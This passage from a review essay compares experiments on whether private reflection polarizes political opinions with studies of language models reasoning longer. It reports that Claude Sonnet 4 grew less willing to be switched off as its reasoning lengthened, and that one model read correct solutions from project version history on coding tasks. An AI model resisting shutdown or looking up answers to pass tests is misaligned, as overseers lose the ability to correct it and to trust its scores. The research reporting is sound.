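These puzzles have arguments that nearly everyone accepts once they understand them, but many other questions don't. Trouche and colleagues cite research by Stanovich and West, who found that on problems like the one about boxers and technicians, arguments for the standard answer were no more convincing than arguments for the tempting one. Political disputes rarely have one decisive argument either, so experiments on them, such as Blumenau's in *Does Reason-Giving Affect Political Attitudes?*, have to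 measure how opinions change rather than whether they become correct.

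## Large experiments on political opinions

Most of the mere thought experiments described so far had between 60 and 250 participants, and most used students. Several newer experiments on political opinions are much larger, with participants recruited online. Most were designed to test something else, such as whether private reflection makes citizens more reasonable, but they also provide evidence on whether thinking alone makes opinions more extreme.

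### Giving reasons before giving an opinion

Blumenau tested the hope, which Goodin shares, that private reflection improves people's political opinions. Psychological theories predict different effects. If people average whatever considerations come to mind, as Zaller proposed, thinking of more reasons should reduce the random variation in their answers and bring a population's views closer together. If people decide by intuition and find reasons afterwards, as Mercier and Sperber suggest, giving reasons should either leave opinions unchanged or make them more extreme. Blumenau cites Tesser for the idea that they might become more extreme.

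The polling company Opinium surveyed 3,010 people in the UK in January 2022. Each answered questions on four of six issues: the top rate of income tax, unemployment benefits, the minimum wage, zero-hours contracts, transgender rights and offensive speech. A random half read a short introduction to each issue and then picked one of five ordered positions. On income tax, for example, these ranged from a top rate of 35% to one of 60%. The other half had to write down the reasons for their view before choosing, with instructions to think very carefully and give as many reasons as they could. In May and June, 2,545 of the original respondents repeated the task, and 1,438 new people also did it. Blumenau preregistered the main analyses.

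The people who wrote reasons took a median of 69 seconds to give an opinion on each issue, compared with 6 seconds for the others, and they typically wrote about 15 to 22 words.

Blumenau compared the two halves on how consistent people's opinions were across issues, how stable they were over time, and how far apart they were on each issue. Blumenau calls the last measure polarization, but it is opinion dispersion, the average distance between each person's answer and the average answer. The table shows how much higher dispersion was among people who wrote reasons, averaged over the six issues.

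| Sample | Difference in dispersion | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First sample, January | 0.000 | −0.029 to 0.033 |
| First sample, May and June | 0.016 | −0.024 to 0.051 |
| New sample, May and June | 0.024 | −0.019 to 0.073 |

Every interval includes zero. The largest value in the table, 0.073, is small, equivalent to about seven people in every hundred moving one position further from the average. Results varied more on single issues. Writing reasons seemed to raise dispersion slightly on unemployment benefits and lower it slightly on income tax, but the experiment was too small to support firm conclusions about any one issue. The effects were no larger among people who pay little attention to politics, who presumably had more new thinking to do.

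If Zaller is right, people who think of more reasons should also give steadier answers over time. But the correlation between people's answers in January and their answers in May or June was just 0.007 higher among those who wrote reasons (interval −0.039 to 0.049). Blumenau takes this as evidence against Zaller's idea that people draw a fresh sample of reasons each time, but notes that people could still be averaging their reasons if they recall the same ones each time. In the first sample, writing reasons made opinions slightly more consistent across issues, with an average correlation between issues that was 0.086 higher in January. This did not happen in the new sample, where the correlation was 0.005 higher.

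### Why this doesn't refute Tesser

Blumenau's participants wrote their reasons before they stated any view. Many presumably had a first reaction while reading the introduction, but the survey didn't record it, so the experiment can't show whether a particular person became more extreme. It can only compare the people who wrote reasons with those who didn't. Participants were assigned to these groups at random, so if a minute of thought makes opinions more extreme, those who wrote reasons should have more extreme opinions on average.

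Dispersion can stay the same when people who all lean the same way become more extreme. Three of the five positions on the minimum wage favoured raising it, so a public that mostly wants an increase could have come to favour it much more strongly without the dispersion of its answers changing.

Blumenau partly addresses this in the study's appendix by repeating the analysis with the share of people who chose either end of the scale, which is closer to a measure of extremity. The average effects were almost identical, so writing reasons didn't noticeably push people to the ends. This makes a large mere thought effect on these issues unlikely.

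It is weaker evidence against a small effect, because the ends of these scales aren't always the strongest opinions. The scale for offensive speech runs from banning none of it to banning speech that offends people over their race, religion, sexual orientation or political beliefs. Someone who would ban only racist speech is one step from the end. After a minute's thought they might feel much more strongly that only racist speech should be banned, but they would still tick the same box.

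People who had to write reasons also dropped out more often. Blumenau expects those who stayed to have been more engaged and to hold milder and steadier opinions. That would make writing reasons look more moderating than it is, which could hide a slight increase in extremity. Giving more weight to people who resembled the dropouts didn't change the results, though this corrects only for characteristics the survey recorded, such as age and education.

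Finally, the survey didn't measure how confident people were, which Blumenau calls an important omission. Tormala and colleagues argue that time to think works partly by making people trust their thoughts. A survey that doesn't measure confidence could miss this effect if people became surer without changing their position.

### Explaining how a policy works

People can write reasons for a view based on values or general principles without knowing much about the subject. Someone might support a flat tax, under which everyone pays the same rate, because it seems fair. To explain how it would work, they would have to say how it would affect government revenue and people on low incomes, and they might find that they don't know.

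Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013), in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, predicted that people would become more moderate when they discovered gaps in their understanding. Earlier research had shown that people overestimate how well they understand everyday objects such as toilets and combination locks, and that trying to explain one lowers their estimate. To reconcile their prediction with Tesser's findings, Fernbach and colleagues suggested that giving reasons leads people to pick out support for their position, while explaining a mechanism makes them face what they don't know.

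In the first experiment, 198 Americans rated how well they understood six policies, including a flat tax and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. They then explained in detail how two of the policies would work. Their average rating of their own understanding fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale. Among the 87 who had rated their positions on the policies beforehand, the average distance from neutral fell from 1.41 to 1.28, out of a possible 3. The other 111 rated their positions only after explaining, so that they wouldn't feel obliged to report a change. Their average distance from neutral was 1.19.

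In the second experiment, the 47 people who explained a policy became more moderate, while the 65 who listed reasons for their position didn't change on average. The test for a difference between the two groups gave an F value of 3.90. Fernbach and colleagues report this as significant, but it is just below the significance threshold for an experiment of that size, which is about 3.93.

When Fernbach and colleagues looked at individual reasons, they found that positions did become more extreme when a person's reason was simply an evaluation of the policy. This is the closest result in their study to the mere thought effect. Someone who wrote that a flat tax is a good idea would have been restating their attitude, much as Downing and colleagues' participants did by repeating theirs aloud.

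In the third experiment, 92 people received a 20-cent bonus that they could keep, turn down or give to a campaign group. Among people who started with strong positions, those who had explained the policy were less likely to donate than those who had listed reasons.

Later attempts to repeat these findings failed. Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, ran two close replications of the second experiment, with 306 and 405 people, and one of the third, with 343. They preregistered all three replications, and none of the key effects was statistically significant. People again said they understood a policy less well after trying to explain it, but their positions didn't become reliably more moderate. FORRT, a group that promotes open research, lists another failed replication, by Walker and colleagues in 2023, on its page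 about replications of the 2013 study, *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*.

So it seems fairly easy to show people that they know less than they thought, but this doesn't necessarily soften their opinions, which may be based on values. Someone who opposes a flat tax because they think the rich should pay a larger share needn't change their mind when they find they can't describe its effect on revenue.

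The failures weaken the claim that explaining moderates people, but not the other 2013 finding, that listing reasons leaves positions roughly unchanged. Blumenau's much larger experiment suggests the same about listing reasons.

### Reflecting alone, with a chatbot, or not at all

A more recent experiment comes closer to Tesser and Cowan's design because it recorded people's views before they reflected. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, by Haiwen Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind and MIT, reports on 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Each person read a neutral summary of one policy and rated their agreement from 1 to 7. The policies were ending federal funding for public broadcasters, requiring some recipients of Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) to work, and letting the police use live facial recognition in public places.

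For the next seven minutes, a third of the participants watched an unrelated video, a distraction like the quiz Tesser and Cowan gave some of their students. Another third reflected alone in writing. The rest reflected with a chatbot instructed to stay neutral and help people examine their own thinking. Everyone then rated their position again, answered other questions, and discussed the policy by text for ten minutes with two people who had done the same task.

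The people who reflected alone had more specific instructions than Tesser and Cowan's students. They had to state their view and their main reason for it, say what they knew and what they were assuming, and consider how someone with a different view might argue. Anyone who followed these instructions should have come up with some reasons against their own position. In Koriat and colleagues' experiments, writing a contradicting reason slightly improved the match between people's confidence and their accuracy.

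Even so, the people who reflected alone ended up slightly more extreme than those who watched the video. The gap was 0.13 points (interval 0.01 to 0.26) on a scale from 0 (neutral) to 3. Cohen's d, an effect size that divides a difference by the variation among people, was 0.14, below the 0.2 that researchers conventionally call small.

| Measured just after reflection | Alone, compared with video | With chatbot, compared with video |
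|---|---|---|
| Extremity of position (0 to 3) | +0.13 (p = .041) | +0.06 (p = .34) |
| Certainty (1 to 7) | +0.10 (p = .33) | +0.12 (p = .30) |
| Own understanding of the policy (1 to 7) | −0.30 (p = .005) | −0.03 (p = .75) |

The difference in extremity is weak evidence. The researchers treated it as exploratory and didn't adjust for the number of comparisons. They made 18 comparisons at this stage, six outcomes for each of three pairs of conditions, so about one would be significant by chance if reflection had no effect. Six were significant, which is more than chance would explain, but the one for extremity was the least convincing. The extremity score also counts any move away from neutral, including by people who switched sides and ended up further out. About three quarters of those who reflected alone gave exactly the same rating as before.

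Li and colleagues write that the increase occurred only among people who reflected alone, and conclude that reflection needn't have this effect. Their data don't establish that, because people who used the chatbot were 0.06 points more extreme than those who watched the video and 0.07 points less extreme than those who reflected alone, and neither difference is distinguishable from zero. The chatbot may have prevented some polarization or made no difference.

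Certainty didn't detectably rise in either condition. Blumenau's survey didn't measure it. This result doesn't support the idea that reflection mainly makes people surer of a position they already hold, but the intervals allow an increase of about a third of a point on the seven-point scale. Certainty about a position also differs slightly from the confidence in individual thoughts that Tormala and colleagues studied.

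Self-rated understanding fell, much as it did in the study by Fernbach and colleagues and in its replications, and here too attitudes didn't become more moderate. The fall came from people who admitted in writing that they didn't know some things about the policy. About 42% of those who reflected alone admitted this, compared with 22% of those who used the chatbot. The same exercise may have lowered self-rated understanding and raised extremity partly because it made some people aware of their ignorance while others mostly rehearsed their case. That is a guess, since the published comparisons of extremity don't separate these two kinds of people.

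The instruction to imagine an opponent sometimes had little effect. One participant who was strongly against police facial recognition wrote several sentences about surveillance and misuse by officers, then one conceding that the technology probably helps find missing people and solve crimes. This person's comments in the discussion were about the risks.

The researchers mainly wanted to know whether reflection would improve that discussion. An AI model scored every message for qualities such as how well it justified its claims and whether it responded respectfully to counterarguments. On a sample of messages, its total scores correlated fairly well (0.70) with those of human raters. Groups whose members had used the chatbot scored higher than groups that had watched the video (d = 0.31), with about 62% of them scoring above the typical video group. Reflecting alone brought almost no improvement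 (d = 0.05, p = .70). The chatbot mainly helped groups whose members disagreed at the start.

After the discussion, people who had reflected alone were only 0.01 points more extreme than people who had watched the video. By then, the mix of opinions in a group made more difference than whether people had reflected beforehand. In groups containing both supporters and opponents, average extremity barely changed during the discussion, from 1.92 to 1.96. In groups without opposing views, it rose from 2.08 to 2.39, an increase more than twice the gap that solitary reflection had produced. But groups weren't randomly assigned to lack opposing views. Most of those that did were discussing public broadcasting, on which participants largely agreed.

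### Arguing with a peer or a chatbot

In *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025) had 203 students argue about divisive issues such as abortion laws. Some argued for their own side, while others, chosen at random, argued for the opposite side and pretended to believe in it. Of these students, 151 spent 25 minutes preparing arguments and then debated another student by anonymous chat. The other 52 only wrote their arguments. Judges decided who had argued best and who was pretending, and students earned more if they won on both counts.

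The table shows how far, in standard deviations, each group's position moved towards the other side. A negative number would mean that the group had moved further in its original direction.

| Task | Right after the task | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Writing for one's own side | 0.13 | −0.22 to 0.48 |
| Debating for one's own side | 0.19 | 0.01 to 0.36 |
| Debating for the other side | 0.61 | 0.43 to 0.78 |
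| Writing for the other side | 0.91 | 0.61 to 1.21 |

The students who wrote for their own side are the closest match to the man on the train, and they didn't become more extreme. If anything, their views softened a little. But there were only about 25 of them, and the interval includes a modest shift toward the extreme. They also rated their position on a five-point scale, so anyone who already strongly agreed couldn't report a stronger view.

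Students who argued for the other side moved towards it whether or not they had an opponent, and much of the shift remained two to six weeks later. So people can become more moderate without meeting anyone else's arguments, as long as the task makes them produce the other side's arguments themselves. The comparison between writing and debating is less reliable, because Gamba and colleagues ran all the debates before the writing sessions and didn't randomly assign students to one or the other.

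Debating may have had a more lasting effect than writing on how students felt about people who disagreed with them. Students who wrote for the other side felt warmer towards their opponents immediately afterwards, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up, while those who had debated for the other side still felt warmer.

Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, replaced the student opponent with a chatbot. Their preregistered experiment had 527 American participants, all Republicans or Democrats. Of these, 469 argued with the chatbot about an issue such as postal voting or oil drilling. Half of the conditions required participants to defend their own view and half the opposite view, and the chatbot always argued the other side. The remaining 58 participants wrote an essay alone, either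 for or against their own view.

People who defended their own view against the chatbot moved further towards the other side than people who wrote an essay defending it (d = 0.43, p = .017). This comparison doesn't show whether the chatbot softened people's views, writing alone hardened them, or both. It also rests on a small number of essays, and the chatbot differed from the essay in two ways, since it was interactive and supplied counterarguments.

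Arguing against one's own view worked less well here than in the student experiment. People who did so with the chatbot shifted less than those who defended their own view (d = 0.20), and no more than people who wrote the same kind of essay alone. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this was because the chatbot argued well for what these people really believed. About 17% of these participants also failed to argue for their assigned side.

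In both experiments, people's opinions shifted when they engaged with good arguments for the other side, whether they heard the arguments or had to write them. This fits Trouche and colleagues' finding that many people gave up a wrong answer after reading one sound argument. The change may not have been deep. In the chatbot experiment, people's opinions on three other issues didn't shift, and their warmer feelings towards opponents had faded when they came back two weeks later to argue about a new topic.

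### How the sizes compare

The older and newer experiments used different scales, so a rough way to compare them is to express each difference as a fraction of the scale's full range.

| Experiment | Difference after thinking | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Tesser and Cowan, four adjectives (32 students) | 0.87 of 14 points | 6% |
| Tesser and Cowan, all descriptions (64 students) | 0.43 of 14 points | 3% |
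| Li and colleagues, alone compared with video (789 people) | 0.13 of 6 points | 2% |
| Blumenau, three comparisons | 0.00 to 0.02 of 4 points | less than 1% |

Blumenau measured dispersion, which matches the average outward movement only if people start on both sides of the average and move away from it. If they do, the largest effect within his intervals is just under 2% of the scale. The interval in Li and colleagues' experiment runs from almost nothing to about 4%, which includes Tesser and Cowan's overall result but not the larger one they found with short descriptions.

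The large experiments are compatible with a mere thought effect on political opinions, but one too small to change most people's answers. An experiment with 64 people would usually miss an effect that size. Small experiments that find a small effect tend to overestimate it, because only an unusually large difference is statistically significant in a small sample. This probably explains some of the gap between old and new results.

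Some of the difference in results may be real. Tesser and Cowan found no effect when students had read eight adjectives, and adults know much more than that about taxes or the police. Adults may also have done most of their thinking about these issues years ago, so that another minute adds little. But Tesser and Conlee found that students' attitudes on political and social issues did polarize with more time to think, which counts against this explanation.

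The older experiments also gave polarization more room to appear. Tesser and Cowan asked each student only about people the student had first rated moderately. The surveys took everyone, including people already at the end of the scale, who couldn't become more extreme. Just before the discussion in Li and colleagues' experiment, participants were on average about 2 points from neutral, out of a possible 3. If only half the participants had room to move outward, an average shift of 0.13 points would mean a shift of about 0.26 among that half. A large experiment restricted to people with moderate first opinions would show whether this accounts for the difference.

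## Experiments that give language models more time to reason

Language models usually answer more accurately when they can reason for longer, and developers have used this to make models much better at mathematics, science and programming. Drops in accuracy are less common, so researchers who find one need to explain what was different about the task or the model.

### The usual gain

Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, tested eight models from 2026 at the effort settings their developers offer. An effort setting, such as low, high or max, controls roughly how much a model reasons without fixing an exact length. On 30 competition mathematics problems, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol answered correctly 55.3% of the time with reasoning switched off, 96.7% at low effort and 99.7% at its highest setting. Seven of the eight models did at least as well at their highest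 setting as at any other. The eighth, DeepSeek V4 Flash, fell from 97.3% at its second-highest setting to 95.3% at its highest. *FutureSim* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 also forecast world events more accurately with more effort, though its top two settings did about equally well.

Some of the gain from higher effort comes from looking up the answer. On 44 programming tasks, GPT-5.6-sol solved 61.4% at low effort and 77.3% at its highest. The project files included their version history, which could contain the correct solution, and the model read that solution on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at the highest. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model solved 59.1% at both settings.

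### Tasks built to find losses

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) found that the length of reasoning made almost no difference to accuracy on standard school arithmetic problems. They therefore put together tasks on which they expected long reasoning to go wrong, and gave them to nine models: three from Anthropic's Claude family, three from OpenAI's o-series, and three that anyone can download (DeepSeek R1, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B).

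In one set-up, the researchers gave the Claude and downloadable models reasoning budgets of up to 16,384 tokens, told them to use the whole budget, and added a phrase such as "think harder". To get answers without reasoning, they switched reasoning off. The o-series models only offered low, medium and high settings. Models didn't follow the budgets exactly, but they wrote more when the budget was larger.

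In another set-up, the instructions didn't mention a budget and each model chose its own length. The researchers asked each question five times and ranked the five responses from shortest to longest. They then compared the accuracy of the shortest responses across all questions with that of the second shortest, and so on.

The first group of tasks were trivial counting questions padded with irrelevant detail. In one, you have a board game and a video game. There is a 13% chance that they came from abroad and a 61% chance that one came from a friend and the other from a friend's friend. You are very unlikely to have more than 38 games, and the number is probably even. How many games do you have? With reasoning switched off, Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 2. With a reasoning budget of 16,384 tokens, it multiplied 13 by 2 and answered 26. While reasoning, it reached the answer 2 more than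 once, but each time it went back to the percentages.

With mathematical distractors like these, Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as the imposed reasoning budget grew. With Python code as distractors, it fell to about 80%. DeepSeek R1's accuracy held up under imposed budgets, but when the model chose how long to reason and the question had five mathematical distractors, its accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest responses to 30% in its longest. OpenAI's o3 stayed close to perfect with mathematical distractors. With Python distractors, it started lower but improved as its effort setting rose.

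Irrelevant details did little harm when they didn't look like material for a calculation. Remarks about philosophy, cognitive biases or AI alignment lowered accuracy by at most about two percentage points. Wording that resembled a familiar puzzle was more misleading. In one question, models were told that in a room of a certain size there is a 50.7% chance that two people share a birthday, and were asked how many rooms there were. The answer is 1, but models often tried to solve the well-known probability puzzle instead. o3 did better when extra distractors made the puzzle harder to recognise.

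In the second family of tasks, models predicted a student's grade on a scale of 0 to 10 from a record of how the student spent the day. One student studied for 6.2 hours, slept for 6.4 and did nine hours of physical activity. His actual grade was 7.3. Opus 4 predicted 7.2 without reasoning, 6.7 with a budget of 1,024 tokens and 5 with 16,384. In the longest trace, it concluded that he must be too exhausted to do well.

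Across 500 students, hours of study predicted grades best, with a correlation of 0.73. As the reasoning budget grew, Opus 4's predictions followed study time less closely and depended more on sleep and stress. When the prompt included 8 or 16 other students with their grades, more reasoning no longer made any model's predictions worse except o3-mini's.

The third family consisted of 200 logic puzzles, in which a model works out from dozens of clues who sits where and who likes what. Under imposed budgets, four models improved and none clearly got worse. But when models chose their own response length, longer responses were less accurate for all nine models.

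### Answers about being switched off

The fourth family was 15 sets of questions about AI risk that other researchers had written. One set of 953 questions tested whether a model would object to being switched off. Claude Sonnet 4 expressed willingness to be switched off in 60% of its answers with the shortest reasoning and 47% with the longest. Over the same range, o3's rate rose from 72% to 76%, and DeepSeek R1's stayed at about 71% or 72%.

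Without reasoning, Sonnet 4 tended to deny any sense of self-preservation. With a large reasoning budget, it often described a reluctance to stop but doubted whether the reluctance was real or simulated.

This is a fall of 13 percentage points in one model on one of 15 sets. Gema and colleagues reported that set in detail because its pattern was clear, and trends on the others were mostly flat or noisy. The questions usually offer two answers, and picking one is weak evidence of what the model would do if someone tried to switch it off. The result does show that testing a model with little or no reasoning can miss answers it gives after reasoning at length.

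### Where the gains stop

Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, measured the accuracy of two downloadable models, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B, at 32 reasoning budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens. (They are a different team from Zhou, Rong and Lin, who planted false hints in a model's trace.) The models answered 60 competition mathematics problems and 198 graduate-level science questions. If a model tried to finish early, the researchers added "Wait" to its trace so that it kept reasoning. When it reached the budget, they closed the trace and made it answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

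| Budget in tokens | R1, mathematics | s1, mathematics | R1, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 37.8 | 33.2 | 41.4 |
| 4,000 | 46.5 | 41.8 | 48.2 |
| 8,000 | 53.8 | 47.1 | 54.8 |
| 12,000 | 55.8 | 47.6 | 54.9 |
| 16,000 | 54.9 | 45.8 | 53.1 |

Most of the gain came before 8,000 tokens. Accuracy peaked at about 12,000 tokens in mathematics and 10,000 in science, and then fell slightly. In a separate set of 500 mathematics problems graded by difficulty, the best results came at about 1,000 tokens for the easiest problems and about 7,500 for the hardest.

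The declines are small. R1's mathematics score fell by 0.9 points between 12,000 and 16,000 tokens, or about half a problem out of 60, although Zhou, Ling and colleagues report that the decline is statistically reliable.

They also counted how often R1's answer switched between right and wrong as the budget grew. From about 7,000 tokens onwards, they report more switches from right to wrong than the reverse, and treat this as the point where longer reasoning becomes harmful. But these counts don't fit the table. From 8,000 tokens onwards they list 61 switches from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, which should have lowered accuracy. Yet accuracy rose from 53.8% at 8,000 tokens to 54.9% at 16,000. At least one set of figures must be wrong or measure something else, so the 7,000-token threshold is unreliable.

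Their reading of individual traces is more informative. In 54 of 80 cases where R1 lost a correct answer, it explicitly reconsidered and rejected it. In 16, it tried a second valid method and made a mistake, and in 10, the trace became repetitive and the answer changed for no clear reason. On one counting problem, R1 had the right answer, 220, after 4,000 tokens. By 8,000, it had decided it had counted too many cases, and changed its answer to 198.

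The inserted "Wait" may have caused some of this. Adding it to the end of a finished trace in effect hints to the model that something is wrong, and Gladding and Ford gave people a similar hint just before the second rating. The technique can do much more damage than the table shows. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) reports that when researchers repeatedly told a model to wait and think more, its average trace grew from 1,100 to 15,980 tokens and its accuracy fell from 87.3% to 70.3%.

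### Does length cause the errors?

A model may write more when it can't solve a problem, so long traces and wrong answers would go together even if the length did no harm. Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions in about 1,000 tokens each and gets 90 right, and answers 100 hard questions in about 8,000 tokens each and gets 30 right. Longer reasoning then appears to lower accuracy from 90% to 30%. But if the model had stopped after 1,000 tokens on the hard questions, it might have got only 20 right, in which case the extra reasoning helped.

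Studies that compare long and short traces across different questions can't separate the effect of length from the effect of difficulty. When Zhou, Ling and colleagues let R1 choose its own length, it was right 71.9% of the time in traces under 4,000 tokens and 44.7% in traces over 12,000. They take this to confirm that the decline they found with forced budgets also happens naturally. However, the long traces came mostly from the harder problems, so difficulty alone could produce the pattern.

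*How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) shows that the link between trace length and accuracy depends on the model. On 500 mathematics problems, DeepSeek-R1 was right 93.3% of the time at its best, in traces of below-average length, but only 44.4% of the time in its longest tenth of traces. Qwen3-30B-Thinking was still right 84.4% of the time in its longest tenth, a few points below its best. A very long trace is therefore a sign that DeepSeek-R1 is struggling, but it means little for Qwen3-30B-Thinking. Trace length can still be hard to interpret after sorting problems by difficulty because, as Hu and colleagues note, it can reflect how closely a problem resembles the training data more than how hard it is.

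Asking a model the same question many times is a better way to compare long and short responses, because differences between questions can't affect the result. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) does this and reports that length hardly matters on questions a model nearly always or almost never solves. On the questions in between, accuracy was highest when a response was about as long as the average correct one, or slightly shorter. But a mistake can still cause a response to be long. For example, a model that makes a mistake early in a logic puzzle will run into contradictions later and write a lot while trying to resolve them.

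Imposing a budget avoids this problem because the researcher sets the length of the reasoning before the model can make a mistake. Tesser and Conlee used the same logic when they varied how much time people had to think. But a budget can't separate the effect of length from the effect of the instruction, such as telling the model to use every token.

The table directly compares the two set-ups used by Gema and colleagues. It shows how many of the nine models clearly got worse with longer reasoning, by the researchers' own criteria.

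| Task | Budget imposed | Model chose its length |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, mathematical distractors | 3 | 7 |
| Counting, Python distractors | 3 | 2 |
| Predicting grades, no examples | 4 | 2 |
| Logic puzzles | 0 | 9 |

On the logic puzzles, longer reasoning seems to be mostly a symptom of a model's difficulties. Gema and colleagues suggest instead that an explicit budget may keep a model from exploring aimlessly. That is possible, but their data can't distinguish the two explanations. The counting results are more convincing because all three Claude models lost accuracy with mathematical distractors in both set-ups. Either the extra reasoning or the instruction to use it all harmed their performance.

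Researchers can also cut traces short, as *Thinking Past the Answer* did after every step, mostly with models that answer questions about images. On a set of visual mathematics problems, one of them, MM-Eureka, was right 38.6% of the time with no reasoning and 48.2% after its full trace. It would have been right 59.5% of the time if it had stopped as soon as it reached a correct answer. So reasoning helped overall, but on about 11% of the problems the model reached the right answer and then ended with a wrong one.

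This comparison avoids the problem with difficulty because both answers come from the same trace. But nobody can stop a model at its first correct answer without already knowing the answer, and a model that keeps changing its mind gets many chances to be right by luck. If it made ten independent guesses, each with a 10% chance of being right, at least one would be right 65% of the time. The researchers point out that models lost correct answers more often on open questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), although lucky guesses should be more common in multiple choice, so luck probably doesn't explain all of the losses. Zhou, Rong and Lin avoided the problem of lucky guesses by restarting a model many times from the same point, and they found much less harm.

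### Models released in 2026

The 2026 tests mostly compare effort settings on the same tasks, so differences in difficulty can't explain their results, though chance sometimes can. For example, on 89 tasks that an AI agent carries out by typing commands into a computer, GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 at its second-highest setting and 73 at its highest. At the highest setting, it solved five tasks it had previously failed and failed eight it had previously solved. Another model, Kimi K3, fell from 80.9% to 73.0% on the same tasks.

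Sun and colleagues ran each of these tasks only once per setting. A model that solves a task 80% of the time at both settings will solve it at the lower one and fail at the higher one in 16% of comparisons. When they repeated a different set of tasks four times, models at higher effort failed previously solved tasks about as often as chance would predict. This suggests that most such failures are noise, but it doesn't rule out a small real effect.

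*Argo-Bench* (2026) tests models on workflows with company data. The GPT-6 and Claude models scored higher with each increase in reasoning effort, but two other models scored slightly lower beyond medium effort. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 26.9 to 26.2, and Qwen 3.8 Max fell from 26.3 to 24.4. Qwen has a smaller context window than the other models and was the only one to run out of context, in 65 runs, so some of its drop may be due to that limit rather than worse reasoning.

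The clearest loss is on *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning from images. On 200 six-step questions, OpenAI's Sol rose from 59.5% correct at low effort to 74.0% at high effort, while a Gemini model fell from 15.5% to 8.0%. Gemini's drop, from 31 correct answers to 16, is unlikely to be chance alone. *CaveBench* suggests that more effort may draw a model's attention to more details in an image without helping it interpret them, so that misread details end up in its reasoning. This would resemble the board game question, except that the misleading detail comes from the model's own reading of the picture.

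*Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) tests how models interpret words whose reference depends on context. GPT-5.2's score rose from 0.156 without reasoning to 0.942 at its highest reasoning setting, but the scores of Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash dipped at the last increase in effort. More effort helped little on the 85 visual tasks in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026). GPT-5.5 improved only from 2.4% to 10.6% while its cost per task rose nearly a hundredfold, and Claude Fable 5 didn't improve at all.

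Losses still occur in newer models, but most are small, appear at the top settings and affect only some models. None of these tests repeats the counting questions from 2025, so they don't show whether newer Claude models would still multiply 13 by 2.

### Systematic and random errors

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has a different problem from one that gives a different wrong answer each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is of each kind. They usually asked each question at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

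error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and count a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If the model is right in 10% of its attempts, its error is 0.9, the sum of a squared bias of 0.81 and a variance of 0.09, so 10% of the error is random. If it is right in 60% of its attempts, its error is 0.4, the sum of 0.16 and 0.24, so 60% of the error is random. The researchers' main results use a slightly different formula, but they report similar findings with this one.

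Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI risk, though not every model on every task. Errors were more random on questions where models reasoned for longer, but they note that those questions were also harder. They therefore split the responses to each science question into a longer and a shorter half. Errors were still considerably more random in the longer half, although accuracy was about the same in both.

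Imposing a larger reasoning budget, by contrast, raised accuracy and made errors slightly less random for every model except Sonnet 4. As with the logic puzzles, a larger budget generally helped, but a response longer than the model's usual length for that question was a bad sign.

Averaging several answers to the same question also made errors less random. In an experiment with o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, as it does in Zaller's account of survey answers when a person averages more reasons. The bias didn't change, so averaging can't fix an error the model makes every time.

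Random errors don't rule out entrenchment. Suppose a model starts with a different answer on each of ten attempts and becomes more confident in that answer as it reasons. Its final answers would vary, so its errors would look random even though it became entrenched every time. To detect this, researchers have to follow each attempt from its first answer to its last.

### Distraction, drift and entrenchment

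The losses fall into a few kinds, including distraction and drift. Distraction here means that the model's reasoning follows irrelevant material in the question. This differs from the distraction in Tesser's experiments, where quizzes kept people from thinking. Distraction can cause drift, so one result can involve both.

| Result | Kind | Did longer reasoning cause the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models count wrongly | Distraction leading to drift | Yes, or the order to use the whole budget did |
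| Grade predictions get worse | Drift towards weak predictors | Yes, for four of nine models |
| Longer logic puzzle responses are less accurate | Probably drift | Unclear, since early mistakes may cause the length |
| Sonnet 4 becomes less willing to be switched off | Drift from the answer scored as safe | Yes, for one model |
| R1 rejects correct mathematics answers | Drift | Partly, but the inserted "Wait" may contribute |
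| Gemini loses accuracy on images | Possibly distraction by misread details | Yes, though the mechanism is a guess |
| Qwen 3.8 Max scores lower beyond medium effort | Partly running out of room | Probably |
| o3 treats a trivial question as a famous puzzle | Closest to entrenchment | Not clearly |

Only the last result looks much like entrenchment. The model seems to decide early what sort of question it faces and then stick with that. The evidence for this is that o3 did better when the puzzle was harder to recognise, which doesn't show that it became more committed as it reasoned.

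Few of these experiments show entrenchment, partly because most of them measure only accuracy. A search for tasks where accuracy falls will therefore mostly find drift. To detect entrenchment, researchers would also have to record confidence, as some do on knowledge questions, where confidence can rise without any gain in accuracy.

The grade predictions share one feature with the mere thought effect: in both, extra thought changed judgements more when there was little information to base them on. Longer reasoning made the predictions worse when the model had only one student's record, and adding example students mostly removed the problem. Tesser and Cowan likewise found an effect only with their shorter descriptions.

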